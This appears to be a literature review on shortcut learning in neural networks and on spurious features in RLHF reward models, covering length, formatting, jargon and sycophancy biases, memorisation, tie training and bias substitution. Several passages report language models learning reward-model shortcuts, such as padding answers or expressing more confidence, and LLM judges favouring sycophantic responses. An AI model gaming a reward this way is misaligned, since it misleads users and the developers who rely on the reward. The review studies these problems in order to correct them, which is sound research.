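The first bit of the staircase alone gives the right label 75 per cent of the time. Learning it reduces the best possible loss from 0.69 to 0.56, adding the second bit reduces it to 0.35, and adding the third reduces it to zero. For a three-bit parity, the loss stays at 0.69 until the network has found all three bits. Learning the second bit of the staircase lets the network identify the examples whose labels are certain, but accuracy stays at 75 per cent, so a developer who watched only accuracy would miss this progress.

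Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, combined parity and staircase rules with shortcuts. In their data, a core rule always gives the label, while an easier rule of the same type, based on other bits, matches the label in a fraction λ of examples. They trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of new examples. For parity, the core rule had 10 bits and the shortcut had four, and for staircases the lengths were 14 and seven.

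The networks learned the parity shortcut well before the core rule. With staircases, they learned parts of both at the same time. In both cases, the shortcut slowed the learning of the core rule, especially when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. The delay was small until λ passed a certain level and then grew sharply, but the networks eventually learned the core rule perfectly even when the shortcut matched 99 per cent of labels.

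Qiu and colleagues explain the delay with a calculation. Suppose the shortcut is right on a fraction λ of the examples, and part of the network has learned to predict from it with confidence λ. The gradient is then 1 − λ on the examples where the shortcut is right and λ on those where it is wrong. Averaged over all examples, the gradient towards the core rule is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the shortcut. This factor is 0.64 for λ = 0.8, 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and 0.04 for λ = 0.99. The gradient shrinks as the shortcut becomes more reliable, but it reaches zero only if the shortcut is always right.

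The calculation assumes that separate groups of hidden units learn the two rules, which matches what the researchers observed. Units that had learned a reliable shortcut mostly kept it after the network learned the core rule. The researchers warn that in a small network these units could take up capacity the core rule needs. When data was limited, slower learning of the core rule also coincided with lower accuracy.

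### Transformers and sensitive rules

Transformers have difficulty learning highly sensitive rules such as parity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) uses sensitivity as a measure of complexity because it is related to other measures, such as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to work out the answer. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer can fit a highly sensitive function only at a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights undo the fit.

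*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result about random weights. For long enough inputs, all but a zero share of possible transformer weights compute a function that has at least one string where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity and "report the first bit" have no such string, so the theory predicts that transformers cannot learn either. In practice, transformers do learn to report the first bit at ordinary input lengths, so the result gives little information about any particular short input.

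The two-region rule has low sensitivity in this sense. If *x* is written as a string of binary digits, the threshold at 0.5 depends only on the first digit and has a sensitivity of 1. The two-region rule has a sensitivity of about 1.27, however long the string is, so a preference for low sensitivity would favour the threshold only slightly.

That preference can matter more when the inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string of bits, flipped some of the bits at random, and trained networks on the corrupted strings. They then tested whether the networks had learned the rule for clean strings. Transformers often learned the parity of four bits out of 20, and also learned to take a majority vote among three or five bits. They learned the parity rule more often than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network.

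These rules are unusual because each is also the best way to predict the label from a corrupted string. For many other rules, the best predictor is simpler than the rule. Suppose the label is positive only if four particular bits are all ones, and each bit has a 20 per cent chance of being flipped. Even when all four appear as ones, the chance that all four were originally ones is only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so the best prediction is always "negative". A network that learns this predicts as well as possible on corrupted strings, but it misclassifies every positive example when the strings are uncorrupted.

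Peters and colleagues tested 3,200 random rules that depended on five to eight bits. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted strings but usually failed on clean ones. The simpler rule often fitted the training data better, so simplicity bias need not be the cause of these failures.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers designed a task in which a much less sensitive rule was almost as accurate on the corrupted strings as the true rule. Transformers learned the less sensitive rule. They could learn the true rule when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, but only within a narrow range of settings. LSTMs also failed on this task, but because they memorised the training data. The transformer results are fairly direct evidence that a preference for low sensitivity can decide between two rules that fit about equally well, although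 the effect depended on error rates that may be higher than those in most natural data.

### What carries over to the two-region rule

The cases differ most in how much error remains once a network has learned the simple part. The table gives the lowest average loss that a network can reach using only that part.

| Data | Simple part | Accuracy | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | One-threshold coordinate | 100% | 0 |
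| LMS-7 with a noisy simple coordinate | One-threshold coordinate | 95% | 0.07 |
| Two-region rule | *x* is at least 0.5 | 80% | 0.34 |
| Three-bit staircase | First bit | 75% | 0.56 |
| Three-bit parity | Any one or two bits | 50% | 0.69 |

Remaining loss helps training only if a small change to the network can reduce it. Parity leaves the most loss, but no small change reduces it. With the two-region rule, a unit that responds only to small values of *x* immediately improves the fit. As with the staircase, this partial solution leads to the full one.

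The results on LMS-5 and MNIST-CIFAR therefore do not apply here, because they concern a choice between rules that fit equally or almost equally well, while the threshold in the two-region rule gets a fifth of the training examples wrong. The noisy-data experiments of Shah and colleagues are a better reason for concern, since their networks kept a simple rule that left errors. But to correct those errors, the networks would have had to find a seven-band pattern in other coordinates, with only a tenth of the examples giving much gradient. In the two-region rule, the threshold misclassifies twice that share of examples, and they all lie together on the coordinate the network already uses.

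The findings of Shah and colleagues also seem to conflict with those of Qiu and colleagues. Shah and colleagues found that a simple rule that was right 95 per cent of the time kept networks from learning bands, while Qiu and colleagues found that one that was right 99 per cent of the time only delayed the learning of a parity. One likely reason is that the first study reused 40,000 examples, which a network can memorise, while the second used new ones throughout. The rules and networks also differed, and the runs with strong weight decay suggest that memorisation was not the only obstacle.

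Network size, data and training time matter differently in each case. Where a simple feature fits perfectly, larger networks did not help in Shah and colleagues' tests. They stopped most runs once the loss was close to zero, so longer training was not a real option. For parity, data and training time have to grow together. For the two-region rule, the amount of data should rarely be the problem, since the chance that 50 random examples all miss the left region is about one in 70,000. A very small network, strong weight decay or a short training run could still keep accuracy at 80 per cent.

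If a reasonably wide network trained directly on these labels stays at 80 per cent accuracy, the existence of a simple threshold is not enough to explain the result. An easy first test would be to train the same network for more steps with less weight decay.

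## Shortcuts in reward models trained on human preferences

Developers often improve a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two of the model's responses, one chosen and one rejected. They use these pairs to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model can therefore learn the reward model's shortcuts. For example, if the reward model gives long answers higher scores because they are long, the language model learns to write long answers.

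### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the chance that a person prefers A is

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)])).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50 per cent. If one response scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73 per cent, and at 2 points higher it is 88 per cent. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss between these predictions and people's actual choices.

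The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a score is a weighted sum of features, this difference is the sum of each weight multiplied by the difference in that feature between the two responses. Fitting the weights is therefore logistic regression (the standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes) with feature differences as inputs. Anything the two responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model, and scores a response by how much more probable it has become since training began.

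### Length, lists and jargon

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting features in several collections of preference pairs. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot site, chosen responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 38.8 per cent of chosen responses and 31.7 per cent of rejected ones. The gaps were usually larger when GPT-4 was the judge. In one collection, bold text appeared in 42.8 per cent of the responses it chose and 16.8 per cent of those it rejected.

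Better responses may contain more lists, so the researchers also made pairs that differed only in format, with 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time and the version with a list 75.75 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Several open reward models had similar biases.

They then created a bias on purpose. They removed all responses with bold text or lists from a training set and added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward model scored the formatted version higher:

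| Added pairs, as share of training set | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 added pairs, in a set of at most 71,600, were enough to create a clear preference for lists. However, the responses in each added pair differed only in format, and no other pair contradicted the preference for lists, so a model with no bias towards simple features would also have learned it.

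Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models' preferences with people's. They used a language model to rewrite responses, strengthening one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. The five features were length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses. The researchers defined miscalibration as the share of pairs on which a model disagreed with the majority of the judges.

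The average for four reward models was 39.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. It was above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness but only about 13 per cent for structure, because people chose the structured versions about as often as the models did. The reward models also chose sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did. But general language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

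All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of pairs of responses. In a sample of 2,500 of these pairs, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4 per cent of the time. They chose the response with list structure 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turn slight imbalances like these into much stronger preferences.

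How often a reward model chooses the altered version doesn't show whether it exaggerates an imbalance in its training data. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4 per cent preference for jargon corresponds to a score advantage of only 0.18. But a model that had learned this advantage exactly would still choose the jargon version 100 per cent of the time if the two responses were otherwise identical, because the higher score always wins. To detect exaggeration, an audit would have to compare the size of the score difference with the difference expected from the training data. Hermann and colleagues made a similar comparison for classifiers, subtracting an optimal classifier's reliance on a feature from the trained classifier's reliance on it.

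The researchers also tried to correct the biases with counterfactual training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. After further training on such pairs, average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points respectively. For length it fell by only 3.4 points. Miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so training against them moved the models' preferences further from people's.

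### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also fit its training pairs by memorising them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training 25 copies of a small reward model on different random subsets of the same data. For each pair, 20 copies trained on it and five did not. If the copies trained on a pair gave the person's choice an average probability of 0.9, and the others gave it 0.4, the pair's memorisation score would be the difference, 0.5.

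They used two collections, one with 57,900 pairs of responses from 21 chat models and one with 137,000 pairs in which both responses came from the same model. They looked for properties of the pairs that predicted the scores.

Relying on length and compliance with the user's request helped the copies judge unseen pairs when the chosen response was the longer or more compliant one. Otherwise, the copies tended to get a pair right only if they had trained on it. In the first collection, the most heavily memorised pairs typically had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. The copies also had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. These results resemble the noisy-data experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which networks learned a simple rule and memorised its exceptions.

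Other memorised properties came from the way the data were collected. In the first collection, the copies favoured responses in the style of chat models that people usually liked, and memorised the cases where people had chosen a response from a less popular model. In the second collection, memorisation was high for users with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference between their English or topics and those of other users.

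Memorisation was also high where the user had strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good reward model should handle the obvious cases with a general rule and memorise only the difficult ones. In the first collection, however, the training loss used the strength of each user's preference, which partly accounts for the closer fit on those pairs. The second collection is better evidence, because the researchers estimated the strength from other users' ratings and did not include it in the loss.

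The analysis is correlational, and the score for any single pair is noisy because only five copies represent the untrained case. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### How a spurious feature gains weight

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) calculate how much weight DPO gives to a spurious feature when data are unlimited. They assume that scores are weighted sums of fixed features and that score differences are small enough for a straight line to replace the logistic curve.

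With one core feature and one spurious feature, the result is short enough to write out. For each pair, take the chosen response's value of a feature minus the rejected response's value. Let μ₁ be the average of this difference for the core feature and μ₂ the average for the spurious one. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the averages of the squared differences, and *C* the average product of the two differences. With DPO's scaling constant set to 1, the weight on the spurious feature is

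*w*₂ = 2(*V*₁μ₂ − *C*μ₁) / (*V*₁*V*₂ − *C*²).

Under the formula, length can get a nonzero weight in two ways. If chosen responses are longer on average, μ₂ is positive and length gains weight, even if length has no connection with quality. If length is correlated with the core feature, that correlation enters through *C* and can give length a nonzero weight even if chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average.

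The two routes can also offset each other. Suppose both features vary equally (*V*₁ = *V*₂ = 1), *C* is 0.8, and chosen responses lead by 0.1 on the core feature:

| Average lead on spurious feature (μ₂) | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the first row, the spurious feature does not predict the choice by itself, but it gets a negative weight because subtracting it removes variation in the core feature that is irrelevant to the choice. In the last row, the features predict the choice equally well and share the weight equally.

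In the middle row, people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the core feature alone. The correlation then gives the spurious feature an average lead of exactly the size that makes the two terms cancel. Correlation with quality is therefore not enough to give a feature weight. This is consistent with the theorem, under which the weight is only "generically" nonzero, meaning in all but special cases. This special case matters because it is the textbook assumption behind reward modelling. Real data can depart from it if annotators like length for its own sake, or if the model's measure of quality is imperfect and length supplies some of the missing information.

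The calculation does not involve simplicity. When the differences vary in every direction, the simplified loss has a single lowest point, and any method that finds it will give the spurious feature the same weight. That weight does not depend on which feature is easier to extract, which one the model learns first, or what share of the model's possible weight settings produce simple functions. A length bias in a reward model is therefore poor evidence of simplicity bias, unless the weight on length exceeds what best fits the training data. The calculation also takes the features as given, so it cannot show whether a network would fail to learn a complicated core feature.

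### Why more of the same data does not help

Moya and colleagues divide the amount by which the model falls short in use into two parts. The first is the error from estimating the weights from a limited number of preference pairs, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. The second is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the conditions of use, which does not change with more pairs from the same source. The weight on the spurious feature does harm only if conditions change in the wrong direction, for example if long answers stop being better on average.

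A neural network that did not meet the theory's assumptions showed the same pattern. When the spurious correlation was reversed at test time, the network's accuracy was about 25 per cent, and larger training sets did not improve it.

More data can reduce reliance on a shortcut when the intended rule predicts the training labels better than the shortcut does, as in Marty and colleagues' coloured-digit experiments. If the model that best fits the training distribution still relies on the shortcut, more data from that distribution cannot remove that reliance.

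### Tie training

Since the problem lies in the training distribution, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, with the winner picked at random.

Training on random labels pushes the model to score the two responses equally. If their scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 whichever one is labelled as preferred. If their scores differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the higher-scoring response is labelled as preferred and 2.13 when the other one is, an average of 1.13. Training can reduce the difference in scores only by reducing the weight on the spurious features, because the core features are the same in both responses.

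In the last row of the table above, suppose ties make up a quarter of the training data and the mean squared spurious difference is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs. The weight on the spurious feature then falls from 0.11 to 0.02, and the weight on the core feature rises from 0.11 to 0.18.

The researchers tested the method on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that had to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not affect quality but were correlated with it in training. They then tested the model with the correlation kept, removed or reversed:

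| Training | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With added ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties greatly improved accuracy under both changes without reducing it on familiar data. However, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when there was none, the opposite of what we would expect if it still relied slightly on the spurious features. The ties may have overcorrected, making the model favour hotels that score low on those features.

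In the hotel experiment, the researchers knew which features were spurious and could calculate each hotel's quality, so finding ties was easy. With real responses, someone has to judge that two answers are equally good, and a judge biased towards length will produce biased ties. The ties need not be exact, since the hotel experiment used near-ties. The method can also work on spurious features that nobody has identified, provided they differ between the tied options.

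Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both responses the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model on ordinary pairs, then pick the ties whose two responses it scores most differently. In tests with 500 ties and reversed correlations, accuracy on a hotel task was 92.1 per cent with the selected ties and 74.6 per cent with randomly chosen ones. On a task where the number of emojis was the misleading cue, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent.

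### Changing the loss

Other methods keep the original pairs and change the loss. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduced PRISM, which measures several shortcut features together, such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy, and penalises correlation between them and the reward. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 per cent for a standard model of the same size. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

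Low correlation with a feature is desirable only if the feature carries no information about quality. The features that Ye and colleagues extract also include ratings of creativity and helpfulness, which most users would want a reward model to consider.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, instead give less weight to training pairs that seem to encourage shortcuts. They make small rule-based edits to the formatting, wording or tone of each chosen response and measure how much its lead over the rejected response changes. The more the lead depends on these details, the less the pair counts in the loss, down to a tenth of its normal weight.

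On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide, this raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for a model with 4 billion weights and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for one with 8 billion. Surface features had misled the smaller model into scoring below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two responses, and it now only matched that figure.

When Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the edits only once, before training, accuracy on the hardest part fell to 38.5 per cent, below that of ordinary training. They suggest that an untrained reward model has not yet developed the shortcuts that the edits are meant to reveal. How much a pair encourages a shortcut therefore depends on both the pair and what the model has learned so far.

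### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Spurious features are often correlated with each other, so a model that stops relying on one may rely more on the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights against a reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

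It is less certain that the model switched to confidence as a new way to earn reward. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty may remove them directly. A small model may also answer more accurately when it has room to write out relevant information. In either case, the penalty would have removed something useful along with the padding.

Attempts to correct reward models have had similar side effects. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting biases. Its preference for bold text had fallen from 95.5 to 77.5 per cent, but its preference for lists had risen from 68.5 to 84 per cent.

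Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias elsewhere. The difference appears only in the responses a language model produces after training against the corrected reward. They recommend testing those responses for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

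Calling this preference "length bias" also implies that length is irrelevant to quality, which is often false. A longer answer may cover a case that the shorter one omits, and users' preference for longer responses may partly reflect this. Moya and colleagues assume that people's preferences would stay the same if a spurious feature changed while the core features were held fixed. Padding fits this assumption, but an added explanation changes the content as well as the length. A correction that treats all length alike will penalise added explanations along with padding.

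## Why a preference model may underfit a rule with several regions

Suppose a rater likes short answers and long answers but not medium-length ones, and a reward model learns from the rater's choices only that longer is better. One explanation is that training settled on a shortcut, because "longer is better" is simpler than the rater's real rule and still gets most pairs right.

Under this explanation, preference models fit simple rules but miss rules with several regions because they learn a shortcut. Noisy labels or too little training could cause the same failure, so the failure alone is not evidence of a shortcut. A literature search found no study that trained a preference model on a known multi-region rule and tested whether a shortcut made it fail. The case for the explanation therefore rests on calculation and on studies of related problems.

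### The two-region rule in pairs

Let *x* be the length of an answer, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The rater likes answers that are short (*x* below 0.2) or long (*x* at least 0.5) and dislikes the middling ones. Between two liked answers, or two disliked ones, the rater chooses at random. Random pairs then divide as follows:

| Pair | Share of random pairs | Rater's choice | Order under a strictly increasing score |
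|---|---|---|---|
| Long and middling | 30% | Long | Correct |
| Short and middling | 12% | Short | Wrong |
| Short and long | 20% | Random | Long always higher |
| Both from the same group | 38% | Random | Longer always higher |

Only pairs in the first two rows have a right answer. They make up 42 per cent of all pairs, and any strictly increasing score orders 5/7 of them (71 per cent) correctly.

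A linear model is more likely to learn "longer is better" from preference pairs than from direct labels. When each answer was labelled as liked or disliked, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy was right only about 54 per cent of the time, because its boundary was in the wrong place. A score for pairs needs no boundary, and the best linear score rises with length and reaches the full 71 per cent.

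A network with a hidden layer can do better by computing |*x* − 0.35|, which orders all the pairs in the first two rows correctly. Training also pushes the network towards this function. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, every pair starts with a gradient of 0.5. Once the network has learned the best linear score, the average gradient falls to about 0.2 on long–middling pairs but rises to about 0.7 on short–middling ones. More than half of the remaining gradient then comes from the pairs that the linear score gets wrong, although they are less than a third of the pairs with a right answer. As with direct labels, learning the simple part of the rule strengthens the training signal for the rest.

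Pairs that compare a short length with a middling one give the most direct evidence of the missing region. Those near the boundary, such as 0.15 against 0.25, show where the region ends. If every short–middling pair compared a length below 0.05 with one above 0.45, the network could put the edge almost anywhere between those values.

Pairs that compare a short answer with a long one can also help, even though the rater chooses between them at random. Random choices push the two scores together, as in tie training. If long answers score above medium-length ones, and short answers score the same as long ones, then short answers must also score above medium-length ones. A network could therefore learn this without seeing any pair that compares short answers with medium-length ones. It can't learn it this way if the developer discards pairs on which the rater has no clear preference.

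### What studies with known preference rules have tested

Moya and colleagues come closest to testing the shortcut explanation. In their neural-network experiment, they passed core and spurious features through a random nonlinear function, so the network had to learn to tell them apart. After ordinary training, its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the spurious features agreed with the true ranking than when they opposed it. Adding ties reduced the gap to about 45 points.

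But the network failed on shifted data. It did well on familiar pairs, so it was not underfitting, and the task did not involve separate regions. Moya and colleagues also attribute the reliance on spurious features to the statistics of the training data, not to the optimiser.

*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum article about the same work, proposes that the optimiser's easiest way to reduce the loss may be to reweight features the model already represents, instead of changing the model more radically. If so, a language model that already represents length, but has no feature for "short or long", might just increase the weight on length. The article offers this as a plausible reason why a linear theory might apply to large networks, but does not test it.

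Other studies use known rules to examine how preference learning depends on the data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) used a two-layer network with random inputs to generate preferences among 16 items. They trained a second network on the resulting pairs. It had the same architecture as the first, so it could always represent the rule.

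Many of the original scores were close together. Replacing them with evenly spaced scores in the same order made the learner much more accurate when it had few pairs, but the gain shrank as the number of pairs grew. Accuracy was also lower when the comparisons linked the items poorly, as they would if short answers were never compared with medium-length ones. But improving the links did not help when score differences were very small. These results show that a learner can miss part of a rule because of which pairs it receives, but the study did not compare simple rules with multi-region ones.

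Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, varied the form of the rule. Their simulated evaluators combined several criteria by adding them, by multiplying them (Cobb-Douglas preferences) or by using only the weakest one (Leontief preferences). Linear regression did well on the additive rule, but a more flexible method greatly outperformed it on the other two.

The linear model fits only the simple rules because it cannot represent the others, so this is not a case of shortcut learning. Kitch and Shah also trained on overall scores instead of pairs, and assumed that a higher rating on any criterion never lowers the overall score. The two-region rule breaks that assumption because an answer gets worse as it grows from short to medium length, so their flexible method could not learn the rule either.

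Kitch and Shah cite interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants applied thresholds or other nonlinear transformations. But a single threshold creates only one boundary, so the interviews do not show how common preferences with several regions are.

### Networks that recover nonlinear preferences

Economists have long fitted neural networks to simulated choices, and their results suggest that such networks can learn complicated rules. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, combined a network with a standard model of choice. The network learned how a person's characteristics affect the weight they give to things such as travel time. On synthetic data, the combined model recovered the nonlinear function behind the choices and predicted them as accurately as the true model. Standard models with the wrong functional form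 gave badly biased estimates.

Han and colleagues also review older simulations. West and colleagues found in 1997 that networks consistently predicted choices made by a non-compensatory rule better than logistic models did. Under such a rule, strength on one attribute cannot make up for weakness on another. Bentz and Merunka found in 2000 that a network could detect thresholds and interactions between attributes, and Hruschka and colleagues found similar effects in real brand choices in 2002. Most early studies used networks with only one or two hidden layers, so even small networks can learn some rules of this kind.

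None of these rules is known to have had two separate positive regions. Han and colleagues also built expert knowledge into their model's structure. Deep networks have done less well on real choices, where two studies in the review found them no better than standard models, or slightly worse. Han and colleagues suspect that small datasets, overfitting or badly chosen training settings explain these results.

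Wang and Zhao found in 2018 that a network could predict that people become more likely to choose an option as it gets more expensive, and that such results varied between training runs. These networks had learned bends that were probably not in people's preferences. This is the opposite of the simplicity bias in the shortcut explanation, which requires a network to miss a real bend.

### Too little data, capacity or training

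If a training set contains too few short–middling pairs, a large network may memorise them without learning the region, and so order them correctly but fail on new ones. A shortage is unlikely when pairs are random, since the chance that 50 random pairs include no short–middling pair is about one in 600. It is more likely when a language model supplies the answers and rarely writes short ones.

The amount of data also matters under the description-length account of Marty and colleagues, in which a learner skips a complex rule until the dataset is large enough for the rule to save more bits in describing the data than it takes to state. Here the full rule should take few extra bits to state, because it needs only one more boundary.

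Label noise can make a correct model look as if it had missed the region. Suppose the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and liked answers score 1 point higher than disliked ones. The rater then chooses the liked answer in only 73 per cent of the pairs that contain one of each. A reward model that has learned the rule perfectly will agree with 73 per cent of these choices, close to the 71 per cent that "longer is better" achieves on error-free labels.

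This kind of noise makes the best-fitting rule harder to find, but does not change which rule that is. At this noise level, the network needs roughly five times as many pairs to get the same statistical evidence. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a design that can isolate the effect. It generates pairs of objects with 20 random attributes and labels them in three ways. In the first, the better object always wins. In the second, it wins with the Bradley-Terry probability. In the third, a simulated decision process produces both a choice and a response time. If a network learns a rule from the first kind of label but not the second, noise is the likely cause of the failure.

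A network can also be too small to represent a rule that scores short and long answers high and middling ones low. The score from one ReLU unit can rise or fall with length, but it can't do both. Even a large reward model can have a similar limit if the developer trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed language model. That layer can express the rule only if some combination of the language model's existing features is high for short and long answers and low for middling ones. Training the whole model removes this limit.

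A network trained too briefly may have learned the increasing score but not yet the rest of the rule. This explanation overlaps with the shortcut explanation, since Qiu and colleagues found that an easy rule can greatly delay the learning of a harder one. If longer training fixes the problem, the simple score may have slowed the learning of the full rule but did not prevent it.

DPO may also cause underfitting. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that most leading preference-tuned models order fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on common datasets. It attributes this to the DPO objective, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model.

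This is because DPO scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. Suppose the starting model makes the rejected response *e*⁴ (about 55) times as probable as the chosen one, and training reduces this to *e* (about 2.7) times. With DPO's scaling constant set to 1, the chosen response's score is now 3 higher than the rejected one's, and the loss is only 0.05. The rejected response is still more probable, but little gradient remains to change that. A language model that starts out favouring long answers over short ones could therefore still favour them after training.

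### A wrong model of choice

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each option one score, whatever it is compared with, but people do not always choose this way. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) describes a survey that asked which of two electoral districts was more compact. District A beat B in 100 per cent of answers, and B beat C in 67 per cent, but A beat C in only 70 per cent. If each district had a single score, A should almost always beat C, because A always beats B and B usually beats C.

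Bower and Balzano suggest that people compare two options on the features that differ most between them. A rater might judge by length when two answers differ greatly in length, and by tone when they do not. A reward model that gives each answer a single score would misfit some of these choices, even if the rater's underlying preferences were simple.

A related problem arises when people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual model assumes people add up the rewards within each clip. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. A two-step clip of it walking towards the goal and one of it walking away both total −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, although most people would probably prefer the first.

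Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. Their model predicted real choices better than the usual one. They also prove that, under the usual model, even unlimited preferences may fail to identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can learn to choose in the way a model assumes.

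### Hidden context

A rater's choices may also depend on something the reward model does not receive, such as how much time the rater has. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this "hidden context". It includes differences between raters, because developers usually pool everyone's choices without recording who made them.

They prove that the fitted scores then rank the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs, a small penalty on large scores and a model that can represent any score function.

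Three raters show how much this can matter. All of them might say that they like short or long answers but not middling ones.

- Rater A always follows the two-region rule.
- Rater B is in a hurry 40 per cent of the time and then prefers the shorter of any two answers. Otherwise B prefers the longer.
- Rater C is in a hurry equally often and then wants a short answer, with no preference among the rest. Otherwise C wants a long answer, again with no preference among the rest.

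| Rater | How often short beats middling | Borda count, short | Borda count, middling | Borda count, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| B | 40% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| C | 70% | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

For rater B, the Borda count rises steadily with length. B prefers the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, and no single score can predict more of B's choices than that, so a reward model that learns "longer is better" has not underfitted them. The short region that B describes in their own taste is absent from the pooled labels. For rater C, averaging keeps both regions, so hidden context alone does not explain a model that misses one.

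The same happens if B is a population in which 40 per cent of people prefer shorter answers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, argue that a single reward model behaves as if it served one person with the average preference, and they propose models that adapt to each user. Their bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss across all users shrinks to zero only if developers add more raters as well as more pairs.

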